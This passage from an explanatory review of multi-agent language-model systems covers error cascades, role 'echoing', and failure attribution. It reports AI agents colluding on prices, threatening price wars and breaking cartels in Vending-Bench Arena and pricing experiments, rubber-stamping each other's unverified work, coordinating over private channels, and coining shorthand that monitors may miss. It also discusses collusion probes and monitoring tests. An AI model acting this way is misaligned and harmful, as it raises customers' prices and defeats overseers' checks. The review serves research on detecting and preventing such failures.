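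The timing of the check matters too. If a single check at the end repaired 80% of the failed jobs, about 93% of jobs would succeed, slightly better than with a check at every step. But by then the agents may have paid for the wrong room. Reid and colleagues point out that agents do well at programming partly because errors show up quickly. In long-term planning, nobody can check whether a plan is the best one, and an early error compounds over every later step.

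### When more agents helped

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them.
- Centrally coordinated agents get their work from an orchestrator, which also checks the results.
- Decentralised agents debate each other's answers over three rounds.
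- Hybrid teams have an orchestrator, but the other agents can also message each other.

They ran these on six benchmarks with nine models, from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That gave 260 combinations, because one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. The prompts and tools were the same throughout, and the agents in a team split the same computing budget that a single agent had.

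| Task | Single agent's score | Change with independent agents | Change with central coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Terminal commands | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |

The changes are relative, so −50% in Minecraft means the score fell from 57% to 28%. Averaged over all the benchmarks and all four kinds of team, using several agents changed the score by −0.3%, which is practically zero.

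The transcripts explain the two extremes fairly well. A question about a company splits into parts, so one agent can read the news, another can read the official filings, and a third can look at the effect on operations. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent needed only three steps. It looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. The team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, then spent its budget on messages between them. Those messages were unnecessary because looking up the recipe is instant and every agent can see the inventory.

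The result with the strongest statistical support is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent scores above roughly 45%, but there are exceptions. Decentralised teams gained 6% on office tasks, where the single agent already scored 63%, and central coordination did badly on terminal commands, where the single agent scored only 34%.

The best size for a team is also unclear. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents out of a maximum of nine, although Kim and colleagues also argue that a fixed budget leaves too little for each agent beyond three or four. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the best number near eight for building applications. But that study counted the tokens each agent used, so it can't show whether eight agents make fewer mistakes than three.

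### What the figure of 17.2 measures

In the scaling study, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents 4.4 times. These figures can't be ratios of failure rates. A single agent failed on 53% of the tasks on average, so even a team that failed on every task would have a failure rate only 1.9 times as high.

Kim and colleagues define two kinds of amplification. Task-level amplification is the team's error rate divided by the single agent's, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. The error rates implied by their average success rates give 63.0/53.4 = 1.18 for independent agents and 53.7/53.4 = 1.01 for central coordination. The 17.2 and the 4.4 are "trace-level" estimates, based on the tokens in the transcripts, of the extra work caused by failures of coordination between agents.

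Independent agents score highest on this measure, at 17.2, which is odd because they exchange no messages and the same study records no coordination failures for them. The study elsewhere attributes the score to individual mistakes passing unchecked into the final answer. That is plausible, but unchecked mistakes are different from extra work.

The amplification factor also had no significant effect on success (p = 0.66) once the statistical model accounted for each team's other features, such as its efficiency. Each kind of team had one fixed amplification value for all six benchmarks, so it would be hard to separate amplification from other differences between the teams. There is decent evidence that unchecked teams do worse, but the effect is closer to 18% more failures than to 17 times as many.

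A small test on newer models gave different results. On web research, using independent agents lowered GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 35%, but raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 40% and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34% to 36%. Central coordination helped all three. The study's formula for choosing the best kind of team had been right in 87% of held-out cases with the older models, but it wrongly chose the hybrid for all three newer ones. Anyone setting up a team with a model from late 2026 should probably run their own comparison.

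### Fourteen ways to fail

Success rates don't show what went wrong. For that, the standard reference is Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, who studied seven popular frameworks with the help of six expert annotators. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. The final version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* comes with more than 1,600 annotated transcripts. Some of the types would look like this in Ana's trip:

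| Failure | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the task's instructions | 11.8% | Books a flight with a stopover when Ana asked for a direct one |
| Approves wrong output | 9.1% | The orchestrator accepts 13:40 without opening the airline's answer |
| Drifts away from the task | 7.4% | Compares travel insurance instead of hotels |
| Doesn't ask when something is unclear | 6.8% | Guesses which of two airports she meant |
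| Stops too early | 6.2% | Reports success before the hotel has confirmed |
| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Reads "late arrival" and books normal check-in |
| Withholds information | 0.8% | Knows about a strike and doesn't mention it |

Misalignment between agents made up about a third of the failures, but agents rarely withheld information or ignored each other outright. A supervisor who watches only for missing messages would therefore overlook most of the failures. These proportions come from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and may well differ for better models.

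There is little evidence from newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to three models on diagnostic tasks. Gemini 3 Flash had fewer failures than the other two. Verification failures strongly predicted failure of the whole task, which fits the arithmetic above. However, the percentages the paper gives for its own runs are the same as those Cemri and colleagues published, so they shouldn't count as a second measurement.

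*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases of agents estimating probabilities together. In one, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, the agents criticised each other's estimates until the one with the correct minority view gave it up. These are single cases, but the second shows that mutual criticism can remove a correct answer.

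Such failures are hard to notice from outside. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, faulty runs often finish without a hard error signal. The log of Ana's trip, for example, would show three completed bookings. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer set of categories meant to help detect failures early, but it draws only on runs that ended in a wrong answer. If the same patterns are common in runs that end well, an alarm based on them would often go off during successful runs.

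### How one wrong arrival time becomes a consensus

After the flight agent writes 13:40, the mistake can become more convincing with each message. The tour agent plans around that time and the hotel agent plans around the tour, so the orchestrator has work from three agents that all fits an afternoon arrival. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives three reasons for such cascades: agents treat each other's output as premises, repetition makes a claim look better supported, and unverified claims are stored and later retrieved.

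In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned this into a model they could fit to real conversations between agents. They planted one false claim and tracked which agents adopted it. An agent counts as having adopted the claim if its output states it, or if its conclusion wouldn't hold without it. The second condition matters because the tour agent can book a walk at 16:00 without writing "13:40", so searching the log for "13:40" would miss its mistake. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it doesn't count.

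Let *s*ᵢ be the probability that agent *i* holds the false claim. In each round, an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ, and each agent that sends it messages has a chance β of passing the claim on:

```
s_i(next) = (1 − δ)·s_i + (1 − s_i)·[1 − Π_j (1 − β·s_j)]
```

The product runs over all agents *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them passes the claim on.

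For a network in which agents message each other directly, the best-fitting values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. In a group of three agents that all read each other's messages, with only the flight agent wrong at the start, these values give each of the other two a 37% chance of holding the false arrival time after one round. The chance rises to 64% after two rounds and 81% after three.

Xie and colleagues also derive that a single mistake tends to grow if β × ρ > δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network, which measures how strongly its connections feed back into each other. When *n* agents all read each other, ρ = *n* − 1, so the three agents have ρ = 2 and β × ρ = 0.74. To stop the false claim from growing, they would have to drop it about 74% of the time in each round, but the fitted rate, δ, is 2.5%.

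With ten agents, ρ is 9 if they all read each other and 3 if one is a hub and the other nine exchange messages only with it. In a strictly one-way pipeline, ρ is 0 because no message returns to an earlier agent, so the test never gives a warning. The claim can still travel from the first agent to the last. In the chain layout that Xie and colleagues tested, 92% of the agents ended up with it.

In their centralised layout, the claim eventually reached every agent. In the scaling study, by contrast, central coordination did better than leaving agents alone. The results probably differ because a hub is a good place to check a claim, but also the fastest way to spread one it doesn't check. Ana's orchestrator protects her only if it compares 13:40 with what the airline returned.

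### Echoing

An agent can also abandon its assigned role and start to mirror its conversation partner, a failure that Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied in *Echoing*. In one example, a customer's agent negotiating for a hotel room began to talk as if it represented the hotel and proposed a package. The hotel's agent accepted the package without correcting the error. A human customer would probably have noticed that something was wrong.

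Each agent in the experiments had an identity ("You are a customer agent booking a hotel room"), an objective, its own tools, and a private utility score that defined what a good outcome was worth to it. Each agent was told to maximise its score and not reveal it. The two agents exchanged only ordinary text, so neither could see the other's tools or reasoning. A conversation ended when they reached a deal or after each had replied 12 times.

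The researchers tested agents in a medical consultation and in three settings with a buyer and a seller (hotel rooms, cars and company supplies). They paired 22 versions of the customer's agent with three sellers and collected more than 2,500 conversations. GPT-4o then judged whether an agent had dropped its role in each completed conversation. It agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150, which is good, but small differences between models that rarely dropped their roles don't mean much.

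| Customer's model | Conversations with echoing, in the three sales settings |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% to 73% |
| GPT-4o | 17% (supplies), 25% (hotels), 58% (cars) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% to 13% |
| GPT-5 | 2% to 10% |

The small open Llama models echoed less often than several larger commercial ones, so size alone doesn't protect against echoing. Extended reasoning helped only slightly, as models that reasoned before replying echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't. The rate was practically the same for low, medium and high reasoning effort.

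Customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that training data contains many more examples of an assistant speaking for a business than for a shopper. In the medical consultations, where the two roles are very distinct, most models didn't echo at all, but Llama 3.1 8B had an echoing rate of 30%.

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, and conversations with echoing were slightly longer than those without (9.6 turns compared with 8.7). This suggests that an agent loses its role as the conversation fills up with the other side's text, although a longer conversation also offers more chances to echo, and a confused agent may take longer to finish. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 rarely echoed, but when they did, they began much earlier, around the third or fourth turn.

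Shekkizhar and colleagues stress that 93% of the conversations ended in a completed deal, so a company that counts deals would not notice the problem. The warning is sound, but they looked for echoing only in completed conversations, so they can't tell whether it makes a conversation more likely to break down.

The researchers tried several remedies. The most explicit instructions told the agent that it represented only the customer and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue. This helped some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate stayed above 60%. Reminding agents of their role every few turns made the conversations disorderly. The best remedy was a fixed reply format with one field for the agent's role and another for its message, which reduced the failure rate to 9%.

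The 9% figure comes from a test of only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini 2.5 models couldn't combine tools with this format. The test therefore left out the model with the worst problem, so comparing 9% with the average for all models exaggerates the effect. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5's low rates suggest that newer models may have less of the problem, but this evidence comes from only one model family.

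### Why a valid credential can't detect this

Suppose Ana wants the €110 room, but her assistant starts to echo the hotel's agent. The assistant praises the view from a €180 room and books that one for three nights. With the €240 flight, the trip costs €780, which is still under her €900 limit.

Every check of identity and authority passes, as with the $195 ticket for the wrong week. Echoing changes the model's text, and none of these checks test whose interests that text serves. Adding "represents the customer" to the agent's signed card wouldn't help, because the card would show the role the operator assigned, not whether the agent still follows it.

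A gateway could enforce Ana's limit of €120 a night, but checking softer wishes, such as a quiet room, requires a person or a second model that has her instructions and reads the conversation. Ana's side can do this alone, because the agent that drifted is hers and its transcript belongs to her assistant's company. But the person or model reading it also sees the private preferences that her agent was supposed to keep from the hotel.

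### Which remedies have evidence

Adding a checker is the best-supported fix. In the scaling study, factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% in the three kinds of team where agents or an orchestrator checked the work, and rose by 4.6% with independent agents. Cemri and colleagues report that task success rose by 15.6% when they added a verification step to an existing system, and by 9.4% when they described the agents' roles more clearly.

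A reduction of 22.7% is much smaller than the 80% in the example at the start. In a job with 20 steps, it would raise the chance of success from 67% to about 73%. Checking also takes extra turns. Centrally coordinated teams took 28 turns per task, compared with 7 for single agents, but succeeded about as often (46.3% and 46.6%). The checking seems mainly to have made up for errors caused by splitting up the work.

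**Independent sources.** In theory, a checker with different weaknesses should be much better than a copy of the worker. Kim and colleagues ran the closest test, mixing models in teams that did web research. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated gained 2 points, mostly because of the stronger model. The study's results for one pair of Claude models are also inconsistent. The pair beats the uniform team by 31% in one place and loses to it by one point in another.

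None of this work measured whether the mixed models made the same mistakes, so the idea remains largely untested. Checking facts against a separate source seems more promising than using a different model. If the hotel agent looks up the flight number with the airline, it doesn't matter whether the two agents tend to misread messages in the same way. *Auditable Belief Updates* calls for recording where each claim came from, so three agents repeating one message would count as one source.

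Xie and colleagues built something like this, a layer that tracks claims from message to message and intervenes when a doubtful one spreads, without changing the agents or their connections. It kept a planted false claim from affecting the final result in at least 89% of runs. This is the strongest result among these remedies, but it comes from the team that designed the layer, and a planted claim may be easier to track than a mistake nobody knows about yet.

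**Structured messages.** Besides the test on echoing, the scaling study offers some indirect support for structured messages. Errors fell most in financial analysis, by 31.4%, which Kim and colleagues attribute to structured numerical answers being easier to verify. If a message had separate fields for flight number and arrival time, ordinary software could compare 13:40 with the airline's record, while a sentence about an afternoon arrival would need another model to interpret it. A structured field can still hold a false value, though, and an echoing agent can write "customer" in the role field and then argue for the hotel.

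**Stopping rules** have the least evidence. Limits on call depth and spending end loops, but they don't make the answer right. Since echoing usually began around turn eight, ending negotiations after six turns might prevent some of it, but nobody in these studies tried that. Hybrid teams took 44 turns per task and did no better than centrally coordinated teams, which took 28, so longer discussions often seem to be a waste.

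The most natural rule, stopping when the agents agree, is risky. Xie and colleagues define a false consensus as a wrong claim that most agents hold for several rounds in a row, which looks just like success from the outside. It would be safer for Ana's agents to finish only when the arrival time matches the airline's record, and to ask her if it still doesn't match after a set number of attempts.

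## Competing agents that agree on prices

Agents can settle on something that benefits the companies they act for at customers' expense, whereas nobody gains when Ana's agents settle on a wrong arrival time. Pricing is a good way to study this because economists can calculate what firms would earn under competition and under a monopoly, then see where the agents' profits fall between the two.

### Cooperation, agreement, and high prices without a message

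Suppose two hotels in Lisbon each let an agent set their room prices. Several quite different things could happen:

- **Useful cooperation.** One hotel is full, so its agent asks the other hotel's agent whether it has a room for Ana. She gets a bed, and both hotels are better off.
- **Explicit agreement.** The agents write to each other and agree that neither will charge less than €140 for a room that used to cost €110.
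- **High prices without a message.** The agents never write to each other. Each sees the other's price on a booking site, and after a few weeks both charge €140 and neither goes lower.

Ana pays an extra €30 a night whether or not the agents wrote to each other, but the legal difference is large because competition law mostly targets agreements. A registry that controls which agents may contact each other also has no effect on agents that only watch each other's prices.

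Researchers who study pricing algorithms define collusion broadly enough to cover both cases. Their definition requires only that learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without anyone having designed them to. Behavior that a paper reports as "collusion" in this sense isn't necessarily what a court would call an agreement.

### The profit index

A common way to measure the result is to place the observed profit on a scale between competition and monopoly:

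```
index = (observed profit − competitive profit)
        / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)
```

If the two hotels would earn 100 under competition and 150 as a monopoly, and they actually earn 140, the index is (140 − 100)/(150 − 100) = 0.8. The index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit, and a price war can push it below 0.

The index can be high even if the agents never agreed on prices. They may simply be bad at setting them. If neither ever tries a lower price, neither discovers that it would earn more. The benchmark could also be wrong. If the hotels' costs have fallen and the true competitive profit is 130, the same profit of 140 gives an index of only 0.5.

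The index can also miss an agreement. If two agents promise each other a minimum price and then both break the promise, their index will be low even though their emails are clear evidence of the agreement.

### GPT-4 against GPT-4

The starting point for language models is the set of experiments in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Earlier work had shown that Q-learning, an older kind of learning program, can arrive at high prices without being told to. But Q-learning needs a long and costly training period in each market, and competitors can easily exploit it. A language model needs no such training, so a shop could start using one immediately.

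In the main experiment, two firms sold similar products for 300 periods, and a separate GPT-4 agent set each firm's price. Each period, an agent received its costs, the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The agents couldn't message each other, and nobody told them that the competitor was a computer. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit.

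We can calculate the firms' incentives from the study's demand formula. With costs of $1 per unit, the competitive price is about $1.47, and each firm earns 22.3 per period. At the monopoly price of about $1.92, each earns 33.7. If both charge $1.92 and one cuts its price to $1.66, it earns about 41 in that period, while the other earns about 20. The firm that cuts its price gains about 7 once, but then loses about 11, compared with monopoly profits, in each period that its competitor responds with competitive prices. A price cut is therefore attractive only to an agent that doesn't expect retaliation.

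Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One version repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Neither version mentioned collusion or price wars.

Both versions led to prices and profits above the competitive level. With the first version, prices were considerably higher and profits came close to those of a monopoly. When the researchers asked those agents, they consistently answered that lower prices increase sales, so ignorance of this doesn't explain their higher prices.

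Some runs ended above the monopoly price, which is bad for the firms as well as for customers. Another weakness of the profit index is that a price above the monopoly level can give the same value as one below it. With this demand formula, prices of $1.74 and $2.10 both give an index of about 0.8, but customers would much rather pay $1.74. Anyone who reports the index should therefore report the prices too.

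### Evidence that the agents avoid price wars

One possible explanation is that the agents were trying to avoid a price war. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. But that's a tiny share of the text, and a model can write a sentence that has no effect on what it does.

Fish and colleagues therefore tested the effect directly by rewinding each run to an early period, replacing one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and letting that agent set a price. They did this for every combination of three sentences, 42 runs, two agents and 12 periods, or 3,024 in total. The resulting prices were substantially higher than the original ones. This is strong evidence that such plans raise prices, although it doesn't show how much of the total effect they explain.

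The prices fit this account. When one agent cut its price, the other tended to cut too, and the reaction faded over several periods. Economists know this pattern from human cartels, where the threat of punishment keeps prices up, but here it appeared without any negotiation.

The result has held up reasonably well in the paper's own checks. It persisted with random noise, unequal demand, different kinds of pricing agent and GPT-5.2, a much newer model. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports a similar result in a market where firms choose how much to sell of several products, and the agents divided the market between them. But all of these are simulated markets with a few sellers, and a real hotel's pricing agent would face dozens of competitors and guests who read reviews.

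### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, runs Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which competing AI agents each run a simulated vending machine. Each agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It has to find suppliers, set prices and answer customers. In the Arena version, the machines stand at the same location, and the agents can send each other emails, goods and money.

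Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 played in the July 2026 games. According to TechFeed, the agents knew that the others were AI models, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. They could report each other to a management address, which accepted complaints but never acted on them.

Inc. Russia describes the first cartel. Each bottle cost the agents $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately lowered its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day, Opus 5 also cut its price to $2.14. Sol then complained to management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified.

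Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) confirms that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six games. It suggested setting minimum prices and dividing the market by product. It also offered competitors wholesale discounts if they charged retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later made similar proposals.

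These agreements were not very stable. Opus 5 broke 11 of them, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Several other groups of models have played the Arena in 2026:

| Games | Models | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 and rivals | Opus 4.6 formed a cartel, and the price of water rose to $3 |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Only Fable 5 initiated collusion |
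| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 took part in all six games |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None in four games |

The February entry comes from Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, and the June entry from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent around six times as many emails to other agents, so it had more opportunities to collude. Andon Labs says this doesn't fully explain the gap, because the share of Fable 5's emails that dealt with coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

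The cartels' effect on the results is much harder to determine. In July, Sol finished first with about $7,400. Opus 5, the most persistent organiser of cartels, came second with about $7,000, and Kimi K3 finished with about $3,200. Without competitors, Opus 5 had averaged $11,182 and Sol $9,619, according to the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. Both earned less in the Arena, but they also had to share customers there. A proper comparison would need the same three models at the same location with email switched off. The published balances also don't include the competitive and monopoly profits needed to calculate the index. The Arena is good evidence that agents will propose and accept price agreements, but we can't reliably estimate from it how much customers lose.

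### Is it the prompt or the simulation?

One objection is that the design of these experiments encourages the behaviour they find. Andon Labs scores the models only on their final balance, and its simulated management never punished any of them. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the test offers individual observations more than a firm basis for ranking models. A model that behaves ruthlessly in a game isn't necessarily dangerous with real money. The pricing experiments also seem to support the objection, since a few sentences in the instructions made a large difference to the prices.

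Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that current models do. That's a fair point, but it leaves open what the models would do in a real shop.

The wording of the prompt affects prices, but in the pricing experiments even the instructions that mentioned undercutting led to prices above the competitive level. A shop owner would naturally write "Maximise long-run profit", and one who has never heard of the research has no reason to suspect that one harmless-looking phrase leads to higher prices than another. Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice has said that "'The model did it' is not compliance", so companies may have to find out how their prompts affect prices.

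The simulation can't be the whole explanation either. The previous version colluded in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 colluded in none of its four in September, which is a striking change even with so few games. The opponents had also changed, but Opus 5.5 itself considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. However, a model might behave better because it knows it's in a test, so the good result deserves as much caution as the bad one.

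### Private channels in a cooperative task

Agents that are supposed to cooperate can collude too. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures this in three tasks: scheduling meetings, sharing out software jobs, and moving patients and supplies between hospitals. Each task has a known formula for the joint score, so the researchers can calculate how a different choice by any agent would have changed the result.

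The measure, regret, is the gap between the score the agents got and the best score they could have got. Suppose four agents share out software jobs, and the best division is worth 100 points. If two of them coordinate in private and the group ends up with 88, the overall regret is 12. To see who benefited, the researchers calculate how much each agent could still have gained by changing only its own choice. If this averages 1 point for the pair that coordinated and 6 for the other two, the pair has a "coalition advantage" of 5.

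The researchers let all agents talk on one public channel, then gave two of them an additional private channel and compared the results. A separate model, GPT-5.4, rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The researchers ran the experiment with 19 models, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions telling the two agents to maximise their joint reward.

| Change after adding the private channel | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour each other |
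|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 |
| Rating of the messages rose by 1 or more | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude even when nobody asks them to, but the count of 11 out of 19 is weak support for this. If the private channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would still rise about 32% of the time. The evidence for an effect of the instructions is much stronger, because 15 or more would rise by chance only about 1% of the time.

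Another problem is that the private channel gives the two agents more room to plan as well as secrecy, and the researchers say they can't fully separate these effects. In one of their examples from the ordinary condition, an agent tells its partner which poster it will make and suggests that they avoid duplicates. This is good teamwork, and it would look like collusion only because nobody else could read the message.

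The agents' messages often didn't match their actions. Some agents planned to collude in their messages and then picked harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage while their messages looked innocent. Across the 19 models, the ratings of the messages correlated only weakly and negatively with the coalition advantage (−0.24 and −0.14).

In the hospital task, colluding pairs that included the agent in charge of supplies reliably succeeded, while agents from ordinary departments often failed because they controlled too little. A supervisor with limited time should probably watch the supply agent first. In further tests, auditing the private channel and checking claims against shared records both significantly reduced collusion.

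### Replacing a colluder isn't enough

A supervisor who finds two colluding agents may want to cut the reward that caused the problem, or replace one of the agents. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested both responses. Pairs of agents had to verify each other's work under a rule they couldn't satisfy, while the reward favoured acceptance. Many pairs started approving work without verifying it. Cahyono saved their histories at that point and continued them under different conditions, with three models.

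The agents still accepted each other's unverified work after learning that the reward had stopped. When a new agent replaced one of the pair and there was no reward, the new agent behaved properly, but the remaining agent carried on as before. If the reward was still in place, the two began colluding, even when the new agent was a different model. Q-learning pricing programs, by contrast, stop colluding when they meet a new competitor.

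The habit was in the agents' memory. Fully wiping that memory ended the collusion in every case, but a partial wipe often didn't. Removing the original cause by repairing the channel also worked. The agents then rejected planted faulty work as reliably as fresh agents did. If a company blocks one agent at the gateway, the problem may remain in that agent's partner, whose notes still describe approving everything as normal.

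### Looking inside the model

Agents that collude may write messages that look innocent, so some researchers instead examine the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it produces text. They train a small program, called a probe, to detect from these numbers whether an agent is colluding.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) trained probes to detect collusion in four openly available models, using a set of scenarios called NARCBench. It reports AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen colluding case higher than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes reached 1.00 on the basic scenarios for all four models. They were nearly perfect on a test with covert signals and well above chance on scenarios with a different structure.

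Those numbers look suspiciously high, and *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) gives a possible reason. In the earlier tests, every colluding agent had been told to collude, and no honest agent had. A probe could get a perfect score by detecting only the instruction, not what the agent decided to do. Such a probe would be useless for agents like those in the pricing experiments, which had no such instruction.

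The paper adds agents that receive the same instruction but refuse it, which a good probe should not flag. It also gives agents identical prompts and lets each choose whether to join in. In another test, which was preregistered, the researchers trained the collusive goal into the model, so no prompt mentioned it. The probes still detected these agents, even from messages written before anything suspicious appeared in public, so they can detect more than the wording of a prompt. But the researchers put that goal there deliberately, and it may be easier to detect than an unintended tendency to keep prices high.

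### Comparing the three tests

| Test | What the supervisor needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading messages | Every channel, in language that a person or a model can follow | Misses high prices without a message, and flags plans that nobody carries out |
| Comparing outcomes | A comparable run without the private channel, and a guess at who is colluding | Mistakes better teamwork for collusion |
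| Examining activations | Access to the inside of the model | May detect the instruction instead of the decision |

The headline results for these tests don't include a false-alarm rate, which is the number an operator would need most. A probe with an AUROC close to 1 can still leave operators reviewing many false alarms. Suppose a probe catches 95% of colluding conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one conversation in a thousand involves collusion, then in 100,000 conversations the probe catches 95 of the 100 colluding ones and also flags 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten alarms are false.

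The tests also suit different people. Lisbon's hotels can read their own agents' emails, but neither can inspect a model that it rents from another company. A competition authority can't observe what last summer's prices would have been without the booking site, but it could put the same pricing agents into a simulated market before anyone uses them, roughly as Fish and colleagues did. For agents inside one company, comparing outcomes seems the most practical test, because the company can close the private channel for a week and compare the results. In the Arena, reading the emails would have been enough.

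### Slang

Supervisors can monitor agents by reading their messages only if they understand them. In September 2026, the New York company Emergence AI published results from simulated societies in which agents from several developers interacted for weeks and developed their own vocabulary within days. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) reports that a "forge-smith" was an agent that makes tools for others, and "name-first" was praise for an agent that puts its name to a statement. Agents based on models from the French company Mistral used "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times to warn that others would judge them by their past behaviour. One Anthropic agent wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands", which apparently meant a document that had survived three independent reviews.

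The examples look much more like shorthand than the secret codes described in the headline. People who work together often invent such words, and an outsider at a hospital or on a fishing boat would also need time to learn them. Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, says that nobody told the agents to invent a language and that other agents picked up the new words. This shows that the vocabulary spread by itself, but not that the agents were hiding anything. One warning appears 5,000 times, which suggests that they weren't trying to hide it.

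The obscure phrases would be evidence of concealment only if the agents used them more when they knew that somebody was reading, or mainly for things they weren't allowed to do. Reid and colleagues list hidden coordination to evade monitoring and language that drifts beyond human understanding as separate risks. Researchers have also studied deliberately hidden messages between agents, but Emergence's examples don't belong in that category.

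A supervisor can still miss a price agreement when agents refer to it in shorthand. If the two hotel agents start to call the €140 minimum "the usual courtesy", a filter that searches for prices and percentages will miss it, even though neither agent was trying to hide it. A person who has followed the conversation from the start would understand the phrase, but someone who first opens the log three months later, after a guest complains, might not.

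## Finding which agent caused a failure

When a job involving several agents goes wrong, someone has to read the log to work out which agent to fix. This is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When. A model receives the log of a failed job and must name the agent that made the decisive error and the step where it happened.

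### A misread date

Suppose Ana has a conference in Lisbon on 5 June and wants to fly there the day before. The invitation gives the date in the European style, as 05/06.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks the calendar agent for the date of the conference |
| 2 | Calendar agent | Reads 05/06 as 6 May and reports that date |
| 3 | Orchestrator | Asks the checking agent to compare 6 May with the invitation |
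| 4 | Checking agent | Replies "confirmed" without opening the invitation |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Tells the flight agent to book a flight to Lisbon on 5 May |
| 6 | Flight agent | Buys a non-refundable ticket for 5 May |

Under the definition in Who&When, a mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. Everything before that step stays the same, and the later steps adjust. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts:

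```
C = all pairs (agent i, step t) where correcting
    i's mistake at t turns failure into success
answer = the pair in C with the smallest t
```

If the calendar agent had reported 5 June at step 2, the flight agent would have bought the right ticket, so step 2 is in C. Step 4 is in C too, because a real check would have caught the wrong date in time. The flight agent followed its instructions and never saw the invitation, so there is arguably nothing to correct at step 6. Step 2 is the earliest step in C, so under the rule the calendar agent is at fault.

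Choosing the earliest step is a convention, and fixing that step may not be the most useful repair. Ana's assistant might benefit more from a better checking agent, which could also catch future mistakes such as a wrong hotel or a misspelled name.

### How three experts labelled 184 logs

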